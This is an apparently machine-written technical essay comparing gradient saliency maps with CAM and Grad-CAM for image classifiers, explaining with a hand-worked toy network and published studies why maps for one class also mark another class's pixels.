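# Gradient saliency maps and class activation maps: which pixels each marks for classes other than the target

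## How the two kinds of heat map are computed

An image classifier gives a photograph a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat", "boxer" or "airliner". A saliency map, or heat map, is laid over the photograph and marks the pixels on which the score of one chosen class depends. Researchers have proposed many ways to compute one, mostly for convolutional neural networks. Gradient methods work backward from the score through the network to the pixels, and mark the pixels where a small change would move the score most. Activation methods stop at a late layer of the network, and mark the regions where that layer responded to patterns that count toward the class.

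In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues computed heat maps for the classes "tiger cat" and "boxer" on a photograph containing both a cat and a boxer dog. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) that lets only positive signals through on the way back to the pixels, gave nearly the same finely detailed map for both classes. Grad-CAM, the activation method that the paper introduces, marked a coarse patch on the cat for "tiger cat" and on the dog for "boxer". Selvaraju and colleagues also masked the photograph region by region and recorded how far each class's score fell. The resulting occlusion maps look much like the Grad-CAM maps, which is some evidence that the separation reflects the network's behaviour and not just the way the maps are drawn.

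One photograph is weak evidence, especially when the inventors of one of the methods chose it. The near-identical pictures also come from guided backpropagation, which departs from the true derivative, rather than from the plain gradient. The paper extends its conclusion to plain gradients only in its text. *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) still describes Grad-CAM as class-discriminative and as one of the most widely adopted visualisation methods, although *CASE* (2025) reports that many activation-based methods draw nearly identical maps for different classes.

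### From pixels to class scores

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a set of Stanford course notes, describes this kind of network as a sequence of layers that each turn one block of numbers into another through a differentiable function. Three types of layer matter for heat maps.

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights learned in training. The layer slides each filter across its input and computes a weighted sum at every position. The resulting grid of values, called a feature map or channel, has high values where the input resembles the filter's pattern. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) usually follows, replacing negative values with zero. A pooling layer then shrinks the grid by replacing each small neighbourhood with its maximum or average. These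 steps repeat many times, so late feature maps are small. Filters in early layers respond to local detail such as edges, while those in the last convolutional layers tend to respond to parts of objects. In VGG-16, a classifier used in much of this literature, the last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a sizeable block of the photograph.

The final part of the network, the head, turns these feature maps into one number per class. That number is the logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

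$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

The softmax denominator contains every class, so the probability of "tiger cat" can rise merely because the logit of "boxer" fell. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this as the reason for using the logit to synthesise images of a class, and its heat maps use the same score. Grad-CAM also uses the score before the softmax. Both kinds of map therefore start from the same quantity, so any difference between them must come from later steps in the computation.

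Both Grad-CAM and the gradient map also need the gradient. The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel value or a feature-map cell is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and the others at the same depth stay fixed. The gradient is the collection of these derivatives. Backpropagation computes it in one backward pass from the logit, applying the chain rule layer by layer. A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged where its input was positive and sets it to zero where its input was negative. A max-pooling layer passes the derivative back only to the cell that held the maximum.

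The backward sweep starts with a 1 at the logit of the chosen class and a 0 at all the others. The zeros remove the other logits from the calculation, but the feature maps that those classes share with the chosen one remain. For example, a channel that responds to fur contributes to both the cat and dog logits, and it responds to the fur of both animals.

### Target class and untargeted classes

The target class is the class whose score a map explains. The person drawing the map chooses it, and it need not be the class that the network predicts or the one that a human would name. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the photograph of the two animals imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" one of about $10^{-20}$. They then drew Grad-CAM maps with "boxer" and "tiger cat" as targets, and the maps still highlighted the correct animals. The "boxer" map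 shows where in the image the support for "boxer" lies, but it doesn't explain why the network predicted "airliner".

All other classes on the list are untargeted. When the target is "tiger cat", an untargeted class can relate to the photograph in three ways.

- **Its object is present.** "Boxer" is the example. The dog has pixels of its own, and one can ask whether a map for "tiger cat" marks them.
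- **Its object is absent.** There is no aeroplane in the frame, so the cat map has no aeroplane to mark by mistake. Some pixels may still raise the logit of "airliner" a little, and anyone who makes "airliner" the target will get a map, because the formulas return one for every class.
- **It is a similar class with support from the same pixels.** Another breed of cat has no animal of its own in the photograph, yet the same ears and whiskers raise its logit.

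The complaint about gradient maps concerns overlap between the map for a cat and the map for a dog. Overlap between the maps for two breeds of cat is not a fault, because a map for "tiger cat" that left out the ears would leave out evidence for "tiger cat". Real pairs of classes often fall between these two cases. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) shows activation maps of one photograph, correctly labelled "dome", for the five classes that the network scored highest. The map for "dome" lies on the round upper part of the building and the map for "palace" on the flat lower part, so the two classes draw partly on different pixels even though they describe the same building.

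A method is class-sensitive if its map changes when the target class changes. A map is class-discriminative if it marks the target's object and leaves out the objects of other classes. It is faithful if it marks what the score depends on. A map can be faithful without being class-discriminative, most obviously when a dog in the picture lowers the cat's logit. The cat's score then depends on the dog's pixels, so a faithful map for the cat marks them.

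### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues start from a classifier simple enough to need no heat map. Suppose the score were a linear function of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$, where $I$ is the image written out as one long list of numbers, $w_c$ is a list of weights and $b_c$ a constant. The size of each weight would then say how much the corresponding pixel matters to class $c$. A deep network is far from linear. Near any particular image $I_0$, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives at that image:

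$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel. To get a single value for the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{\text{colour}} \left| w_{ij,\text{colour}} \right|$$

The map has the same resolution as the photograph and takes one backward pass to compute. A high value means that a slight change to the pixel would change the target's logit a lot. The map does not show whether the logit would go up or down, or how much of the current logit the pixel accounts for, and its values do not add up to the logit.

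Simonyan and colleagues printed maps for randomly selected test images from the 2013 ImageNet competition, but only for the network's top prediction on each image. With no map for a second class to compare, readers could hardly have seen a problem with other classes.

### CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the method of Zhou and colleagues. It applies to networks with a particular head. After the last convolutional layer comes global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the average of all its cells. A single layer of weights then turns those averages into logits. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at location $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of locations, and $w^c_k$ for the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$. The logit is

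$$S_c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The formula first averages each channel over the image and then adds up the channels. Both operations are sums, so their order makes no difference, and one can swap them:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

The expression in brackets has one value per location. That grid of values is the class activation map:

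$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The average of a class activation map (CAM) over the image is exactly the class's logit, so CAM splits the score into contributions from locations, which the gradient map does not do. Zhou and colleagues set the final layer's usual constant term to zero and report little to no effect on classification. A location contributes a negative amount if it activates channels with negative weights for the class. The map's grid is coarse, 14 × 14 cells in two of their networks, and they enlarge it to the size of the photograph before overlaying it.

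Even when the score is split exactly at the last layer, the split over pixels is approximate. Each cell of a late feature map depends on a wide patch of the photograph, but the enlarged map assigns the cell's value to just the part of the image at the cell's position.

CAM's main drawback is the head it requires. To use the method on AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels and the pooling head, and trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million images. In most cases, classification accuracy fell by one or two percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues put the loss for VGG-16 at about three points. Using CAM on a classifier already in use therefore means explaining a modified copy of it.

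### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM does not need the special head. In a general network, further layers lie between the feature maps and the classes, so no weight $w^c_k$ connects a feature map directly to a class. Selvaraju and colleagues use an averaged gradient instead.

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Send the gradient of the target's logit back to those feature maps, and stop there.
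3. Average the gradient over all locations, separately for each channel, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative results to zero:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij} \right)$$

5. Rescale the values for display and enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.

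On a network that has CAM's head, the two methods give the same map up to a constant factor, except that Grad-CAM applies a final ReLU, which Zhou and colleagues do not. The derivative of the logit with respect to each cell of channel $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$, so its average over all locations is also $w^c_k / Z$. Grad-CAM's weights are therefore CAM's weights divided by $Z$, a constant that disappears when the map is rescaled to a common range.

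That ReLU sets negative cells to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that these cells "are likely to belong to other categories in the image", and that without the ReLU the maps sometimes highlight more than the target. To test this on ImageNet, they drew a box around the largest hot region of each map and counted an error if the predicted class or its box was wrong. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. They also found that Grad-CAM maps located the cat progressively worse when computed at shallower layers of AlexNet and VGG-16.

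### Where the gradient stops

The names of the two families are misleading because Grad-CAM, a class activation method, also uses gradients. Recent papers classify it differently. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) lists it under gradient-based methods, while *CE-FAM* (2025) lists it under methods that weight activation maps, separate from those that send scores back to the pixels. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* groups it with the plain gradient as a "gradient-only" method and interprets both as showing how the prediction would change if a pixel became brighter. Of the two, this interpretation fits only the plain gradient, because Grad-CAM's value at a location includes the activation there and its gradient never reaches the pixels. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) is more exact. It groups Grad-CAM with the backpropagation methods but notes that its gradient stops at the last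 convolutional layer instead of continuing to the input.

The term "activation-based" is also ambiguous. It can refer to activation maps like those of CAM and Grad-CAM, which lie over a given photograph, or to synthetic images that researchers generate to excite one unit or one class as strongly as possible.

*There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) describes these methods as extracting some numbers at each location of a chosen layer, then combining them into one. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the target's score with respect to channel $k$ at a location, and $x_k$ the activation of that channel at the same place. The gradient map is $\max_k |g_k|$, computed at the input image, where the channels are the colours. On a network with global average pooling, CAM and Grad-CAM are the positive part of $\sum_k g_k x_k$ at the last convolutional layer. The gradient map therefore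 keeps only the largest gradient magnitude at each pixel, while Grad-CAM multiplies the gradients by the activations and adds the products with their signs.

### A network with three locations

A network small enough to work by hand shows what these choices do. Its "photograph" has three locations: one on a cat, one on a dog and one on the background. Each location has three input numbers, $u$, $v$ and $f$, which play the part of the colour channels. A ReLU turns $u$ into a cat-part channel (think of a detector for pointed ears), $v$ into a dog-part channel (a detector for a boxer's muzzle) and $f$ into a fur channel. The head averages each channel over the three locations and applies one set of weights per class:

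- cat: 2 for cat parts, −1 for dog parts, 2 for fur
- dog: −1 for cat parts, 2 for dog parts, 2 for fur

Both animals have fur, so the fur channel supports both classes equally. The inputs and the channel values are these:

| Location | Inputs (u, v, f) | Channels after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, −1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Dog | (−1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Background | (−1, −1, −1) | (0, 0, 0) |

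The channel averages are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. The cat's logit is 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 5/3, and by symmetry so is the dog's, so the softmax gives each class a probability of one half.

The gradient map for the target "cat" uses the derivative of the cat logit with respect to each input. The head averages over three locations, so the derivative with respect to each channel cell is a third of the channel's weight: 2/3 for cat parts, −1/3 for dog parts and 2/3 for fur. In the last step back to the inputs, the ReLU sets the derivative to zero wherever its input was negative. This leaves (2/3, 0, 2/3) at the cat, (0, −1/3, 2/3) at the dog and zeros at the background. The map takes the largest absolute value at each location, which gives (2/3, 2/3, 0).

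With "dog" as the target, the gradient is (−1/3, 0, 2/3) at the cat, (0, 2/3, 2/3) at the dog, and zero elsewhere. The largest absolute values at each position are again (2/3, 2/3, 0). The gradients for the two targets differ, but their maps are identical and mark both animals equally strongly.

At each location, CAM on the same network multiplies each channel's value by its class weight and adds the products. For "cat", the cat's location gets 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4, the dog's location gets −1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 1, and the background gets 0. For "dog", the cat's and dog's locations swap values. Grad-CAM divides these values by three, and its ReLU changes nothing here because no value is negative.

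| Method | Target | Cat location | Dog location | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | cat | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Gradient map | dog | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| CAM | cat | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| CAM | dog | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | cat | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | dog | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0 |

The average of the CAM values for "cat" is (4 + 1 + 0)/3 = 5/3, which equals the cat's logit, as expected from the derivation. Each activation map is strongest on the target animal and a quarter as strong on the other animal.

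The stopping point of the gradient and the way the map combines derivatives can also be changed separately. If the gradient stops at the channels, as in Grad-CAM, but the map still takes the largest absolute value without any multiplication, the result for "cat" is 2/3 at all three locations. This is worse than the ordinary gradient map because it also marks the background. If the gradient instead goes all the way to the inputs, but the map multiplies each derivative by its input and adds the signed products, the result is (4/3, 1/3, 0), the same as Grad-CAM. In this network, the multiplication and signed sum separate the animals, and stopping the gradient at the channels does not help.

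The equality may not hold in a real classifier, because it depends on having only one ReLU between the inputs and the channels. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers, and Rebuffi and colleagues found that features are less sensitive to the class the closer they are to the input. Where the gradient stops therefore probably matters a good deal in VGG-16.

The signs of the derivatives matter in both settings. Selvaraju and colleagues tried a version of Grad-CAM that takes the absolute value of each derivative before averaging. In the small network, this changes the dog-part weight for "cat" from −1/3 to 1/3, and the map for "cat" becomes (4/3, 1, 0). The mark on the dog grows from a quarter to three quarters of the mark on the cat. On ImageNet, the same change lowered the localisation error slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. They warn that this score does not fully capture discrimination between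 classes, because most ImageNet images contain only one class.

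## Why a plain gradient marks pixels of other classes

In the three-location network, the gradient map for "cat" marks the dog as strongly as the cat, while CAM marks the dog only a quarter as strongly. The difference comes from what a derivative measures, how the gradient map reduces several derivatives to one value per pixel, and what the classes share inside the network.

### Sensitivity and contribution

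The sensitivity of a score to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel changes. The pixel's contribution is how much its present value adds to the score, compared with a neutral value such as zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference with two investments. The capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, so the sensitivity is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second. If someone invests $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. Sensitivities help an investor decide where to put one more dollar, while contributions explain where the capital came from.

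A gradient map shows how sensitive a class's logit is to each pixel. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, say that such a map answers the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" but not what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) says that the map indicates which pixels one would have to change to make the image look more or less like the class to the network. A map for "cat" can easily mark a dog's pixels, since changing them may well change the "cat" logit.

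Teaching material often blurs the distinction. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one that the network is "looking at". Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object. They took the top 5% of pixels in each map as seeds, used a colour segmentation algorithm to grow an object from them, and entered the resulting boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. On 46.4% of the test images, none of their five guesses had both the right class and the right box. Their method was trained without object locations. The winner used them and had an error of 29.9%. Large gradients therefore often fall on the object, but most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so we can infer little from this result about whether large gradients also fall on a second animal in the frame.

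A logit can be highly sensitive to a location that contributes almost nothing to it. Suppose the background in the small network's input has a trace of furry texture, so its fur input is 0.01 instead of −1. The ReLU there becomes active, the derivative rises to 2/3, and the gradient map for "cat" is 2/3 at all three locations. Yet the background adds only 2/3 × 0.01, or about 0.007, to the cat logit.

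A gradient can also be small on pixels that matter to the target class. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the input accounts for the whole output, yet the derivative is zero, an effect called saturation. If a clear view of the cat saturates the relevant units, the gradients on the cat shrink, and the dog may look more important than it is after the map is rescaled for display.

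A simple method called gradient times input moves from sensitivity toward contribution by multiplying each derivative by the value of its input. Montavon and colleagues describe the product as combining two conditions, that the feature is present and that the model reacts to it. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) treats the multiplication as the step that turns a sensitivity into an estimate of the change in the score. In the original small network, the dog's location gets −1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1 = 1/3. Erasing the dog by setting its three inputs to zero lowers the cat's logit by the same amount, from 5/3 to 4/3.

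### Evidence against the target

In the small network, the dog's muzzle lowers the "cat" logit by 1/3, and its input has a derivative of −1/3. Once the map takes absolute values, this derivative looks the same as one of +1/3, which would support "cat". The table shows how much the map depends on the way it combines the derivatives at each location.

| Value shown at each location, for "cat" | Cat | Dog | Background |
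|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute derivative (the gradient map) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Sum of absolute derivatives | 4/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Signed sum of derivatives | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, summed | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| CAM divided by three | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Keeping the signs weakens the dog's mark because the muzzle then cancels half of what the fur adds.

In the ordinary gradient map, the fur hides this effect because its derivative of 2/3 is the largest in absolute value on the dog. If the dog is hairless, with a fur input of −1, the only remaining derivative at its location is the muzzle's −1/3. The gradient map then marks the dog with 1/3, half as strongly as the cat, even though this dog only lowers the cat's logit. CAM gives the location −1, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU sets it to zero. Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value maps out of their comparison of methods because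 such maps cannot separate positive from negative evidence.

The derivative's sign is harder to interpret for pixels than in the small network, because it describes the effect of brightening the pixel. A dark pixel in a cat's pupil may have a negative derivative because brightening it would make the pupil less recognizable, even though its darkness is evidence for "cat". Interpreting the sign therefore also requires the pixel's value, which gradient times input takes into account by measuring it relative to zero.

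Even then the signs may be wrong. Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of pixels from images and compared the change in the class's output with the sum of the values each method had given those pixels. All the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign of the change poorly on Inception V3, a large ImageNet classifier. The agreement was much better on small networks. Dropping the absolute value removes one cause of false support, but in a deep network it doesn't guarantee that the negative marks lie on the right animal.

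The last three rows of the table agree for reasons particular to this network. The signed sum equals gradient times input only because every input with an open ReLU is 1. If the dog's fur input were 2, the signed sum at the dog would stay at 1/3, while gradient times input and CAM divided by three would rise to 1. The latter two agree because each channel cell equals its own input whenever its ReLU is open. This requires a network with a single ReLU layer, no constant terms (biases) and no mixing of neighbouring locations. VGG-16 meets none of these conditions, so the two maps need not agree there.

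A weaker relation holds in deeper networks. Montavon and colleagues show that in a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input, summed over the whole image, equals the score exactly. This works for any function where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, says that the function must be linear. That is too strict, because the small network is not linear and its values still add up to the cat's logit of 5/3. However, a correct total does not ensure that each animal's pixels receive the right share of it.

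### Features that several classes share

Erasing only the dog's fur lowers the cat's logit from 5/3 to 1, so the score depends on the fur and a faithful map for "cat" has to count it. CAM counts it too, which is why its mark on the dog is weak but not zero. The overlap between the two maps here comes from the classifier. Erasing the fur also lowers the dog's logit from 5/3 to 1, so the fur doesn't help the classifier choose between the two animals. A map would have to explain the cat's score relative to the dog's to leave the fur out.

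However, the gradient map exaggerates the overlap because it takes the largest absolute derivative at each location, so one strong shared feature can determine the value there. With the fur weight at 2 for both classes, fur ties with ears on the cat and outweighs the muzzle on the dog. If the fur weight is halved to 1, the gradient map for "cat" becomes (2/3, 1/3, 0), which is highest on the cat, and CAM becomes (3, 0, 0). A plain gradient can therefore separate a network's classes when they have less in common.

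The overlap is probably greater in the layers nearest the pixels, where features depend less on the class. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, point out that an object and the rest of its photograph often contain the same low-level patterns, such as edges, which do not identify the class alone. The gradient passes back through the filters that detect these patterns, while an activation map uses only late channels and so avoids much of this overlap.

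### Shared ReLUs and pooling choices

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, make the stronger claim that the target class has no real influence on which pixels are highlighted.

1. On the way forward, the image determines which ReLUs are open and which cell wins in each max-pooling region. The choice of target class comes later and changes none of this.
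2. On the way back, only units with open ReLUs and winning cells receive any signal. The pixels that feed these units are the only ones that the map can mark.
3. If one picks another target class, the same units receive a signal. Its values may differ slightly, but the pattern of zeros and non-zeros stays the same.
4. The pattern of pixels in the map is therefore independent of the class.

They tested layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the score backward from each layer to the one below. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, they drew maps for the three highest-scoring classes of each image and a fourth map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. All four maps were almost identical. They did not test plain gradients, relying instead on the argument and on earlier work. Their LRP rule also uses only positive weights in all layers but the first, so it discards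 information that the gradient keeps.

The first two premises are right, and the third is right about the zeros. The conclusion needs more than that, since a heat map shows the size of each value as well as whether it is zero. Ancona and colleagues write the derivative as a sum over all paths from the pixel to the logit, where each path contributes the product of its weights and of the ReLU derivatives along it. In a network with CAM's head, one can group the paths by the late channel through which they pass:

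$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = \sum_k w^c_k \, J_{ki}$$

Here $x_i$ is one input value, $w^c_k$ is the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, and $J_{ki}$ is the derivative of the channel's average with respect to that input. $J_{ki}$ includes the effects of all the active ReLUs and pooling choices and is the same for every class, while the weights $w^c_k$ differ between classes. If all the $J_{ki}$ for a pixel are zero, the pixel is dark in the map for every target class. Otherwise, its derivative can be large for one class, small for another and negative for a third.

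In the small network, the inputs with open ReLUs are ears and fur on the cat, and muzzle and fur on the dog, whichever class is the target. But the derivative for the ears is 2/3 when the target is "cat" and −1/3 when it is "dog", and the signed sums separate the animals. CAM's map also depends on the class, even though CAM uses the same feature maps, with zeros in the same cells, for every class. Common zeros are therefore not enough to make a map independent of the class.

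Gu and colleagues themselves rely on these differences in size. They observe that pixels that matter for the target get higher values in its map than in the maps for other classes. They subtract a map for the other classes from the target's map to get one that follows the class. This subtraction would leave nothing useful if the maps carried no information about the class.

A weaker version of the argument is plausible. The same edges dominate $J_{ki}$ for many channels, so maps for different classes may look alike even though their values differ, especially once absolute values have removed the signs. Some indirect evidence suggests that a plain gradient depends on more than the picture's edges. *Saliency Maps* reports that the plain gradient passed a check in which researchers replaced learned weights with random ones to see whether the map changed, while guided backpropagation failed.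 But random weights also change which ReLUs open, so this check cannot separate the effect of the class weights from the effect of the open paths.

### Marks for features that are absent

A gradient can also be large where the image has none of the target's features, because adding them there would change the score. Shah and colleagues studied this with artificial images in which they knew where the evidence was.

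Each image in BlockMNIST, a dataset made by Shah and colleagues, has two square blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and this digit is the image's class. The other block holds the same pattern in every image, a square with two diagonals, so it carries no information about the class. The digit has a 50% chance of being on top. Shah and colleagues trained two kinds of network on these images: a ResNet-18, which is convolutional, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer. Both reached 99.99% accuracy. When they blacked out the uninformative block, the predictions stayed the same on almost every image. Yet the gradient maps of both networks marked both blocks.

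Shah and colleagues suspected that the other training images caused the mark. A digit can appear in either position, so the network learns to respond to digits in both. The gradient at the empty position then reflects how digit-like changes there would affect the score. They call this feature leakage. To test the idea, they trained new networks on images with the digit always on top, and the mark on the lower block disappeared. When the digit was moved to the lower position, these networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, close to chance, so they had learned nothing useful about digits there. The results also held for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits together.

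Shah and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified version of this problem. Each input is divided into blocks. One block, chosen at random from the first half, carries the class signal, and the others contain only weak noise. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient has the same size on every block in the first half. Its gradient is zero on the second half, where the signal never appears. The gradient therefore marks every block that could carry the signal, without distinguishing the one that does in the given input. The theorem guarantees only that such a classifier exists, but networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way in experiments with ten single-number blocks.

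Much of this happens because the gradient measures how sensitive the class score is to each pixel rather than how much the pixel contributes to it. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weights and is the same for every image. The weight is large wherever a signal might appear, so the gradient marks that position even when the input there is zero. Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove that mark. But in BlockMNIST the uninformative block contains white strokes, so multiplication cannot remove every mark.

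It is harder to tell whether ordinary photographs have the same problem, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of each image by the absolute gradient for the predicted class and made two versions of the dataset, one with only the top-ranked pixels and one with only the bottom-ranked pixels. They then trained new networks on each version and compared their accuracy. If large gradients mark the important pixels, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

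For MLPs on photographs of house numbers, the top-ranked pixels gave a better classifier than the bottom-ranked ones. On small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST), the ranking was no better than a random one. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the bottom-ranked pixels gave the better classifier whenever the researchers kept less than about 40% of the pixels. Multiplying the derivative by the sign of the input improved the ranking for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking for the MLP on Fashion MNIST was still no better than chance. The test assumes that a retrained network relies on the same features as the original, which the researchers call its main weakness.

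BlockMNIST comes closest to the cat-and-dog case, but its square with diagonals belongs to no class, and each image contains only one digit. The experiment shows that a gradient can mark a region that did not decide the prediction. The same mechanism probably makes the gradient mark a dog when the target is "cat", since cats appear in all parts of training photographs, but Shah and colleagues did not test an image with objects of two classes.

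It is also unclear how much of the mark on the square is an error. Occlusion, which covers part of the image and records the change in the output, marked the uninformative square too. Covering parts of the square must therefore have changed the score at least slightly, even though blacking out the whole square almost never changed the predicted class. A map of the score can be partly right about such a region and still mislead a reader who wants to know what decided the class.

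### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

Two popular methods average many gradients in place of using one. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often a black one, and moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$. It averages the derivatives along the way and multiplies the average for each pixel by the pixel's distance from the baseline:

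$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

The values add up to the image's score minus the baseline's, a property called completeness. This fixes the saturation example. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 1/2, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the full output.

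SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many copies of an image, each with different random noise added. *Saliency Maps* gives the usual settings as 50 copies and a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. It averages them because derivatives fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images, and the training objective does not favor smooth ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the result as the gradient of a smoothed version of the network. The averaged map still measures sensitivity, so its values do not add up to the score.

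Integrated gradients keeps the sign of each contribution unless the visualization removes it. With SmoothGrad, the order of averaging and taking absolute values matters. Averaging signed gradients first cancels fluctuations around zero, but if the maps already contain absolute values, a steady negative derivative on the dog's muzzle still looks like support.

Neither integrated gradients nor SmoothGrad removes the features that the classes share. In the small network with a baseline of zero, the ReLUs stay in the same state from the baseline to the image, so integrated gradients gives the same (4/3, 1/3, 0) as gradient times input. The fur still contributes to "cat", as it should. SmoothGrad, applied to the gradient map with noise of about 0.2, leaves the dog's mark at practically 2/3, because such noise almost never turns off a ReLU whose input is 1. On a background with a fur input of 0.01,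 the noise turns off the ReLU about half the time, so SmoothGrad reduces the false mark from 2/3 to roughly 1/3. Integrated gradients reduces it to about 0.007.

Integrated gradients varies which ReLUs are open along its path, and SmoothGrad varies them across its noisy copies. But at each point on the path, or in each noisy copy, the same ReLUs are open whichever class is the target. Integrated gradients gives zero to any pixel that equals the baseline, which prevents leakage there, but a dog's pixels seldom equal it. Shah and colleagues found that both methods still marked the uninformative block of BlockMNIST, with SmoothGrad doing so at all three noise levels they tried.

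*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) starts from integrated gradients and considers paths other than the straight line, which also satisfy completeness. But completeness fixes only the total attribution for the target class, not how a path divides that total between the cat and the dog.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) changes the network instead, combining adversarial training (training on images with small alterations designed to mislead the network) with smoothing of the feature maps. Adversarial training had the clearest effect in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. Gradient maps of adversarially trained networks marked only the digit in BlockMNIST, and their top-ranked pixels gave the better classifier on all four photographic datasets. Shah and colleagues do not establish how adversarial training suppresses leakage. The adversarially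 trained networks were also less accurate on unaltered images, and their maps explain those networks, not the standard classifiers they replace. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* computes its maps for the predicted class and defines stability by how the maps respond to small changes in the image, so a stable map can still consistently mark pixels of another class, such as those of the dog.

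## Modified backward rules and the loss of the class signal

The near-identical cat and dog maps in the Grad-CAM paper came from guided backpropagation, which alters the signal passed back from the logit to the pixels, as do DeconvNet and some forms of LRP. These methods produce cleaner maps than the plain gradient, but the alterations remove most of the difference between maps for different target classes. Researchers disagree about whether the plain gradient has the same fault.

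### The rules for a ReLU and for a weight

In the backward pass, each ReLU has an input saved from the forward pass and a signal arriving from the layer above. For the true gradient, this signal is the derivative of the target's logit with respect to the ReLU's output. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, distinguish three methods by which of these two numbers must be positive for the signal to pass. The true gradient requires only a positive forward input, DeconvNet, a method of Zeiler and Fergus, requires only a positive signal, and guided backpropagation requires both.

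| Forward input | Signal from above | True gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

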